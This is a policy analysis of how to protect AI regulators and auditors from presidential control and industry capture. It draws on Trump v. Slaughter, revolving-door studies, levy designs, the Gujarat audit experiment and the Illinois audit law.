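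More generally, if a board has *n* seats and evenly spaced terms of *T* years, a seat opens every *T/n* years. A government that needs *m* seats for a majority fills the last of them between *(m − 1)T/n* and *mT/n* years after taking office. For this board, that is between two and three years. A five-member board needs ten-year terms to ensure that a four-year government can't gain a majority through expiring terms alone. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven seats and fourteen-year terms, so a majority takes six to eight years if nobody leaves early. But with longer terms, a bad appointment also lasts longer, and members' knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly.

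### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, had most of these safeguards. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Trump named a new chair on the first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. In March, Trump fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The stated reason, that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, is not one of the grounds for removal in the statute. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

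Those courts followed *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision about the same agency and the same words. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving a cause. The Court held that Congress could forbid this because the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and involved no part of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

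On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises executive power by writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies in federal court. A federal AI regulator that could order a developer to withdraw a model would almost certainly exercise executive power too.

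Roberts's main practical argument was about accountability. Voters can dismiss a president but not a commissioner, and they know whom to blame if one person is in charge. Roberts also argued that an agency cut off from the president is still exposed to politics, because Congress gains influence over it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC because they could name its chair, shape its budget and remove commissioners for neglect. She argued that the Constitution also values stability and impartiality, and that Congress and the president should decide how to balance the competing values. She also pointed out that the FTC's other safeguards depended on removal protection. Without it, a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut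 a seven-year term short at any time.

The accountability argument is more convincing for general policy, such as how much risk from AI the public should accept, than for individual cases. Voters are unlikely to learn that a regulator quietly dropped an investigation of one developer, and even less likely to choose a president because of it.

But removal protection also keeps bad appointees in office. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, recounts that Humphrey got the job after a failed run for the Senate, apparently more for party loyalty than for expertise. Gorsuch also describes his close ties to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated. Humphrey publicly called the FTC an instrument of oppression. A conflict-of-interest rule of the kind Ireland lacked might have disqualified him, but the Court's 1935 ruling protected him from removal.

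Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* argues that the independence was always partly an illusion, because commissioners who defied a president took risks and those who cooperated could expect rewards. There is some truth in this, but an example in Gorsuch's opinion complicates it. The Securities and Exchange Commission has no removal protection in its statute, yet for decades presidents and courts generally treated its members as if they had it. Custom can therefore protect a regulator without statutory protection, though Trump's dismissals show how quickly a president can abandon it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) counts dozens of dismissals from independent commissions since January 2025.

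Political control of an AI regulator could be used to punish one company as well as to spare another. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, three days after their launch. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely. The company said the order did not explain the security concern. A president could already dismiss a commerce secretary at will, so removal protection at other agencies would not have prevented this. But the order shows the kind of power a president would hold over an AI regulator whose leaders serve at will.

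### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook stay in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while the case continues. Trump had tried to fire Cook, whose term runs until 2038, in August 2025 over allegations that Cook committed mortgage fraud before joining the board.

The majority held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Trump's social media post demanding Cook's resignation did not meet these requirements. The Court did not fully define "cause", but it set a substantial threshold. The reason must show that the person is unfit for the job, and cannot be an excuse to install someone more agreeable. The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook meet that test, and Trump may try again to remove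 her using a proper procedure.

The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's removal protection because the majority saw the Federal Reserve as continuing an early tradition. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 that were largely outside the president's control, because the founders feared political manipulation of money. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve's protection the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era precedents in future cases.

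An AI regulator would probably not qualify, because no eighteenth-century institution resembles one. The same reasoning arguably applies, since politicians may also be tempted to accept long-term danger from AI for a short-term economic gain. But when Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy, the majority answered only with history. Putting the regulator inside the Federal Reserve would not solve the problem, because the Court declined in a footnote in *Cook* to approve new regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The Federal Reserve's existing authority over banks might cover how they use AI, but that is a small part of deployment safety.

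### What an American designer can still use

*Slaughter* is about the president's power to remove federal officials, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own officials from dismissal. Whether a state can do so depends on its constitution. Some constitutions give the governor broad power to dismiss officials, while in many states voters elect the attorney general separately.

Federal law could still override the law that a protected state body enforces. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) reports that, within days of the ruling, the FTC issued a policy statement asserting that its statute could override some state AI laws, even though the statute does not expressly provide for this.

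At the federal level, Congress can still require Senate confirmation and set general procedures for how an agency makes rules, gathers evidence and decides cases. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring quorums and supermajority votes. If a five-member board needs four votes to act and no party may hold more than three seats, the president's party needs at least one vote from outside it. The president could fire the members from outside the party, but the board would then have too few votes to act.

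Whether it is safe for a board to lose its quorum depends on the board's powers. If developers need its permission to release a model, releases have to wait, but if it only punishes breaches afterwards, developers can do as they like. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump fired one of its members, and could no longer decide cases.

Congress has long set qualifications for federal offices, and *Slaughter* does not forbid this. Congress could limit whom a president can choose by requiring technical expertise or several years away from the industry. The legal limits on such requirements are unclear, and a rule so narrow that it effectively picks the appointee would invite a legal challenge.

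An agency can also have stable funding that doesn't depend on annual votes in Congress. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve. But such funding mainly protects an agency from Congress, and the president can still dismiss the bureau's director.

Civil service law still protects most of the staff who would test models and prepare cases, but less securely than before. Gorsuch notes that a 2026 regulation moved tens of thousands of positions into a category with weaker protection. *Slaughter* also does not settle how far Congress may shield lower-ranking officials from the president.

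### Legally untested options

The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these options since *Slaughter*.

**Publishing reasons for a removal.** A statute could let the president dismiss a regulator for any reason but require a public explanation first. Federal law requires 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before a president removes an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside an agency. Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving that notice. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, noting that the president could give notice and fire them again. Requiring an explanation may make a dismissal politically harder, but it does little to keep the official in office.

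**Limits on directions.** Courts would probably strike down a law that forbade the president to direct an AI regulator, because Roberts based the ruling on the president's general control over those who execute the laws. A law requiring publication of any White House instruction about a particular company would interfere less with that control and has a better chance of surviving, though an official could evade it by giving the instruction over the phone.

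**A separate tribunal.** The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist courts outside the regular federal judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) examines whether such tribunals can survive presidential control. An AI tribunal with protected judges could reject a politically motivated penalty, but it could not make a removable prosecutor bring a case.

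Roberts distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate. Congress might therefore be able to create a protected institute that works for it, testing models and publishing the results, as long as the institute cannot give orders or punish anyone. The British and Canadian institutes also have no enforcement powers. It is uncertain how far the institute could compel a developer to hand over a model.

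When the Supreme Court strikes down an agency's removal protection, it usually leaves the agency's powers in place, so the president gains control of powers that Congress meant for an independent body. Taking them back normally requires a two-thirds majority in both houses, because the president can veto the repeal. Congress could include a fallback clause in the original law, under which certain powers, such as blocking a release, lapse if a court invalidates the protection. This would prevent the president from gaining control of those powers, but it would also give developers a reason to challenge the law.

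**Private verifiers.** Wilf-Townsend suggests moving routine testing to licensed outside organizations whose leaders the president can't dismiss. The government would still grant and review their licences, but longer licences and a formal process for ending them would give it fewer chances to interfere. Courts could object that Congress had given too much public power to private bodies. The arrangement also wouldn't protect verifiers from pressure by the companies that may choose and pay them.

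## Protecting money, staff and expertise from industry influence

A regulated company can influence an enforcer by offering its officials better jobs, withholding information they need, or lobbying the legislature to cut the enforcer's budget. Protecting the enforcer's leaders from dismissal does little to prevent this, because much of the pressure falls on ordinary staff, outside advisers and the legislators who vote on the budget.

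### How companies reach a public body

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a general-purpose AI developer. The experts looked at a list of ways that companies influence policy and said which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies managing information, usually by withholding it, in 9.

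Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They also said little about enforcement, probably because the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published by Birhane, Angius and colleagues in June 2026, gives a broader list of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. To compile it, seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports, and the team combined their notes with earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil.

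The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a set its own experts had collected, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately. Their labels matched exactly for 21 articles, partly for 44 and not at all for 35. After settling the differences by discussion, they counted 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

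That total is weak evidence of how common capture is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' own set but in 3% of the Reuters articles, so the result depends heavily on which articles the team read. Some labels also cover conduct that would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, such as a company complaining publicly that rules are unfair. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any mechanism changed a regulator's decision.

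The list could be better used as a checklist for judging an enforcement body, for example by asking whether its officials own shares in developers, meet them privately, or move to and from jobs with them. The articles contained ten cases of people moving between government and industry, and in four of them the official held a stake in a company while in office.

### Lobbying, information and shared assumptions

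Spending on digital lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to Zenner and Koomen. The five largest American platforms together had more than one meeting a day with the Commission. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Most of this lobbying probably aims to shape rules, but it may affect enforcement too. American bank regulators, for example, were less likely to act against banks that lobbied.

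Companies also know far more about their models than regulators do, but they don't seem to exploit this by flooding the public record with technical evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

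A count of citations misses the information that matters most for enforcement, such as unpublished test results and records of safety incidents. A developer can leave these out. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more and can produce more statistics. A regulator that can run its own tests can argue about those details from a much stronger position.

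Shared assumptions are harder to detect, because an official may see a problem the way the industry does without having received anything from it. An article on ProMarket gives an example from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. None of the enforcement attorneys its author identified at the SEC in 2015 left for traditional work representing shareholders who sue companies, and only five of those there in 2019 had done such work before. This could reflect pay or skills as much as outlook. Still, an AI regulator that hires all its evaluators from the same few developers risks adopting their view of what counts as an adequate test. Hiring some people from other safety fields, and some who have criticised the industry, would help.

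### Evidence on future jobs

Critics call the movement of staff between regulators and industry the revolving door. They fear that officials will go easy on companies that might later hire them, but officials might instead be tougher, to show off skills that employers value. The evidence from studies of two American agencies is mixed.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications. The paper links just over a million applications to the examiner who decided each one, the firm that filed it and the examiner's later job. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical specialty, so examiners could not simply pick easy cases from firms they liked.

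Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. They were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The patents examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests the examiners approved weaker inventions.

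Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* cautions that the data do not show examiners' intentions. A firm might, for instance, hire an examiner after a good experience with that person, though this would not easily explain the leniency towards nearby firms that never hired the examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann think an unspoken understanding is more likely than an explicit deal.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied the SEC's trial lawyers. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes*, covers 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Roughly a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times.

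IR Magazine's *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers may suffer greater penalties, study shows* describes an early version of the study, which found tougher enforcement when the SEC's lawyer later joined a firm that defends clients against the agency. In those cases, the SEC collected a larger share of losses as damages and was more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant, and criminal proceedings were more likely. The published version also mostly supports the idea that lawyers advance their careers by showing expertise, although it contains some evidence of leniency.

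These results may not conflict. The SEC data cover only cases that the agency brought, so an investigation that a lawyer quietly dropped would not appear in them. The patent data include both failed and successful applications. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

SEC lawyers and patent examiners also do different jobs. An SEC lawyer argues in public against opponents who can see how good the lawyer is. A patent examiner makes many decisions that attract little attention, and busy supervisors approve most of them without much scrutiny. Publishing a critical test of an AI model is more like the lawyer's work, while privately accepting a developer's safeguards is more like the examiner's. If the comparison holds, an AI regulator should worry most about its staff's unpublished decisions to take no action.

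### Banks with two supervisors

Officials can be lenient without hoping for a job. In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining banks that have a state charter. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the supervisors. The law fixes the schedule in advance, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient one, and both apply the same rules to the same bank. The research covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, with an examination every 12 or 18 months, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

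Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans when a federal supervisor was in charge. The more lenient a bank's state supervisor was relative to its federal one, the more likely the bank was to get into severe trouble later. This makes it less likely that the federal supervisors were simply too strict.

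Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the supervisors cared about the local economy and to what staff and money they had. They found no evidence that the revolving door explained it. An AI regulator could likewise be lenient because its government wants a developer's data centres, or because nobody on its staff can challenge the developer's test results. Restricting where officials may work after they leave would solve neither problem.

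### Appropriations, levies and multi-year budgets

Annual appropriations keep an enforcer answerable to the legislature, but they also let companies lobby for cuts every year. A legislature can use such cuts to weaken enforcement without openly opposing any particular decision.

Multi-year funding makes these chances rarer. But a five- or seven-year budget can fall behind when the cost of testing models changes quickly, and a later legislature can still reopen it. In July 2025 the US Congress nearly halved the cap on what the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve.

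An industry levy makes developers pay for their own supervision, so the regulator does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for tax money. The main risk is that companies will expect something in return. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. Congress renews the programme every five years, after the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. If the deadlines caused these problems, the harm came from the conditions attached to the fees.

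Zenner and Koomen would fund their proposed agency through both dedicated lines in the EU budget and fees on the companies it supervises. They point to the fee that the largest online platforms already pay under the Digital Services Act, capped at 0.05% of a platform's worldwide net income. Net income is a poor basis for charging AI developers, because a developer that makes a loss would pay nothing, however much supervision it needed.

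The fee calculation also needs a secure legal basis. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on the fees it charged Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act.

### A levy on ten developers

Suppose a regulator has 250 employees, each costing €200,000 a year including offices and computing, for an annual budget of €50 million. Ten developers fund it in proportion to their revenue from AI models. Developer A earns 40% of the total, Developer B 20%, Developer C 12%, and the other seven together 28%.

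Developer A therefore pays €20 million, enough for 100 of the 250 employees. If it leaves the market or withholds payment during a long court case, the regulator has to make deep cuts. The regulator's managers know this even if Developer A never makes a threat.

A smaller share can also create dependence. Washington Mutual, whose 2008 collapse was the largest bank failure in American history, had provided between 12% and 15% of the revenue of its main federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Banks could switch supervisors by changing their charter. The fees therefore gave the office a reason to keep its largest payer, though they may not explain why it was so lenient.

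A formula in the statute would prevent developers from bargaining with the regulator over what they owe. Each developer could owe *B × r/R*, where *B* is the regulator's budget, *r* is the developer's revenue from AI models and *R* is the total of that revenue for all ten developers. The legislature would set *B* for several years at a time, and the regulator could not offer anyone a discount.

The formula alone still leaves the regulator dependent on Developer A for 40% of its money. The statute could cap each developer's share at 25% of the budget and have the government pay the shortfall. That would reduce Developer A's bill to €12.5 million and cost taxpayers €7.5 million. The regulator could also build a €12.5 million reserve over five years through a surcharge of €2.5 million a year.

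| | Developer A's annual bill | Share of budget lost if A stops paying | Time the reserve covers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula only | €20 million | 40% | None |
| Formula and reserve | €20 million | 40% | 7.5 months |
| Formula, reserve and 25% limit | €12.5 million | 25% | 12 months |

The reserve gives the regulator time to recalculate the bills. If Developer A leaves for good, Developer C's bill rises from €6 million to €10 million, and the seven smaller developers' bills also rise by two thirds. These eight developers would then have a reason to lobby for a smaller regulator, so phasing in the increase may be wise. The 25% limit also makes the regulator depend on the government for 15% of its budget, and that contribution needs a multi-year commitment too. Fines should go to the treasury, because a regulator that keeps them has a financial reason to find breaches.

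### The AI Office's capacity

Funding protects a regulator only if the regulator can hire people with the right skills. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the Office's original target as 140 staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. If the 36 people are the safety unit, it has just over a third of the staff they recommended.

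Zenner and Koomen suggest ten employees for each supervised company, the ratio at the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. They expect general-purpose AI and data rules to cover 10 to 14 companies, and arrive at 140 employees. Part of the work concerns data protection, so this figure is not directly comparable with the evaluation unit's 36.

Low pay makes these posts hard to fill. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical roles, converted to US dollars:

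| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000 |

EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, which narrows the pay gap with companies, but company employees often also receive shares. The American patent examiners whom Tabakovic and Wollmann studied earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, and those with a law degree could make up to $160,000 by moving to a law firm. AI evaluators therefore face a considerably larger financial temptation than those examiners did.

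The AI Office cannot match AI companies' pay, but it could at least compete with the British institute. The Commission's rigid employment rules and slow recruitment make this difficult. The United States has dealt with a similar problem by letting the SEC and bank regulators pay more than the normal civil service scale.

Evaluators also need a lot of computing power. The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Office's plans remain unclear, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Renting from a commercial cloud provider would create a conflict of interest if that provider develops the models being tested or has invested in their developer.

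### The Scientific Panel

A regulator short of specialists can ask outside experts for help, but some may have undisclosed ties to the companies it is investigating. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to the AI Act's Scientific Panel for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them. Because a formal warning from the panel can lead the AI Office to evaluate a model, a conflict of interest could affect whether an investigation starts.

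Article 68 of the AI Act requires panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. The Commission also appointed a separate Advisory Forum, which includes industry members.

Article 68 does not specify how recently an expert may have worked for a developer, or whether a research grant or free computing time from a developer makes an expert ineligible. Wei and colleagues point out that academics often need industry's computing resources to study large models. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave a panel with little experience of the most advanced systems.

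A more practical rule would bar experts who currently work for a developer, advise one for pay or own its shares. Those with grants or computing credits could disclose the amounts and stay out of matters involving the company that provided them. Zenner and Koomen propose an agency that would keep a standing register of its advisers' past and present commercial relationships. Advisers would have to wait before working on matters involving a former client, and a well-supported complaint would lead to a hearing. The agency would also need to check a sample of the declarations, because a register relies on people to report their own conflicts.

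### Rules for people who move

A regulator needs some staff who have built or tested frontier models, and many of them will have worked for a developer or will want to later. Conflict-of-interest rules should therefore limit what staff can gain from the regulator's decisions without making the job unattractive.

**Divestment** means selling investments that create a conflict. Officials should sell their shares in every supervised developer, because an official who owns shares in Developer A might benefit from a harsh decision against Developer B. But shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell, and a sale can bring a large tax bill. American law lets federal officials postpone capital gains tax when they sell to avoid a conflict and reinvest in approved assets, such as diversified funds. Without similar relief, a divestment rule could put off many of the best candidates.

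**Recusal**, or standing aside from a case, is hard to rely on when a regulator supervises only a few developers. A former employee of Developer A may be the only person on staff who understands its systems. The regulator could let that person explain technical points in writing, so colleagues can challenge the explanation, and leave the decision to others. Officials should also stand aside from a company's cases as soon as they start discussing a job with it.

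**A cooling-off period** restricts the work officials can do for some time after they leave. Its value depends on what it covers. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined a law firm, he could not appear before the agency for the firm's clients for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that he could still give advice behind the scenes. A ban on such advice would close that gap but be harder to enforce.

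Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results do not by themselves justify cooling-off periods. These periods can discourage talented people from joining an agency, and the prospect of a better job may make staff work harder. Because a waiting period only delays the reward, an official may still want to please a future employer.

Paying people while they wait would make the restriction easier to accept. In the levy example, if ten evaluators left for developers each year and the regulator paid each of them €100,000 to wait a year, the cost would be €1 million, or 2% of the budget. But a year is a long time to be away from this field, and an evaluator's knowledge of unreleased models soon loses its value. Six months may be enough for most technical staff, with a longer period for the people who decide cases.

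A second reviewer needs time and resources. Supervisors at the patent office had to review every application, but they had their own cases and a strong incentive to keep production high, so their approval was mostly a formality. An AI regulator could require two people to agree before it closes an investigation or accepts a developer's safeguards, and give the second reviewer enough time to repeat the important tests.

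## Private auditors: who chooses, pays and checks them

A regulator that cannot hire enough evaluators can require developers to use private auditors instead. An audit firm can pay its staff more than a government can, and no president can dismiss its managers. But if a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to write the report the developer wants. A developer that dislikes a report can hire a different firm next year, and other developers may avoid the firm that wrote it.

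Company accounts, credit ratings and food safety all depend partly on auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. The experiment was about factory pollution in India, but it is probably the best evidence available to anyone designing an AI audit.

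### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to get an annual audit. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper because the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification.

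However, the plants chose and paid their own auditors. They said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

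- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Their staff arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
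- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% were above it in the back-checks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits under the old system falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

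The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest firms joining the new system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

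Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Honest audits probably led plants to cut pollution only where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

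Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. But every auditor in the new system started getting it at the same time, so this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked, an auditor could collect a higher fee without doing better work. An auditor who needed the plant's business next year would still have a reason to be lenient, even with occasional back-checks.

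The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period. Gujarat's regulator nonetheless adopted random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research.

### When shading a report pays

To shade a report is to make the result look better than the auditor believes it is. An auditor who cares only about money will not do this if

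*q × L > G*

where *q* is the probability of getting caught, *L* is what the auditor loses if that happens, and *G* is what it gains by shading. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler made a similar argument in 1974, when they proposed paying law enforcers enough that they would have something to lose by taking bribes.

Suppose an AI auditor has four developers as clients and earns a profit of $1 million a year from each. Developer A hints that it will hire someone else if the next report is critical. The auditor expects to keep a satisfied client for four more years, so it gains $4 million by softening the report. If the regulator catches it, the auditor loses its licence and four years of profit from all four clients, or $16 million. It also pays a $4 million fine, so its total loss is $20 million.

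Shading is unprofitable when the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If the regulator back-checks 20% of audits, as in Gujarat, the chance reaches 20% only if every back-check catches the shading. AI tests are noisy, so suppose a back-check catches it half the time. The chance of getting caught is then 10%, and the expected loss is $2 million, half of what the auditor gains.

The regulator could check more audits, or reduce the gain from dishonesty by assigning auditors at random. An assigned auditor does not lose Developer A's business by being honest. It might still save money by skipping tests, or accept a bribe. The table uses an assumed value of $1 million for these remaining gains.

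| Arrangement | Chance of getting caught | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Gain from shading | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, 20% of audits checked | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Developer chooses, 50% of audits checked | 25% | $20 million | $5 million | $4 million | No |
| Random assignment, 20% of audits checked | 10% | $20 million | $2 million | $1 million | No |
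| Random assignment, 20% checked, fine but no loss of licence | 10% | $4 million | $0.4 million | $1 million | Yes |

In this example, random assignment has as much effect as a large increase in checking, but it fails if the auditor has no licence to lose. Higher pay gives an auditor more to lose, but it is not enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit.

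The formula is useful for checking a draft law, because each clause on choice, payment, checking or punishment should change at least one of the three terms. Auditors do not always calculate this way, however. Many would refuse to slant a report at any price, and others would gradually adopt their client's view without noticing.

### What American laws and bills provide

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue is more than $500 million.

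The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. The Act forbids the developer from tying payment to the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules stop a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but the developer can still replace an auditor after a bad one. The Act also lacks some of the protections that Gujarat already had when 29% of its audits were false. It does not provide for state certification of auditors or limit how many years one firm can audit the same developer.

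An Illinois auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who understand the safety of these models, but no agency has to confirm this competence. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, but the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who slants a report. Fraud law might still apply, and getting caught would damage the auditor's reputation, but the chance of getting caught looks small without planned back-checks.

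The rules on access are stronger. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. But it can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. There are good security reasons for these limits, but they could leave a second auditor with few records to use when trying to repeat the work.

The auditor gives its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the state has no explicit right to the full report. The Act exempts any full reports the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some anyway. A better rule would have the auditor send the full report directly to the attorney general.

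The auditor mainly assesses whether the developer followed its own safety framework and published the required information, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) created a voluntary pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Legislators later replaced the pilot with provisions that a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) calls "substantially similar".

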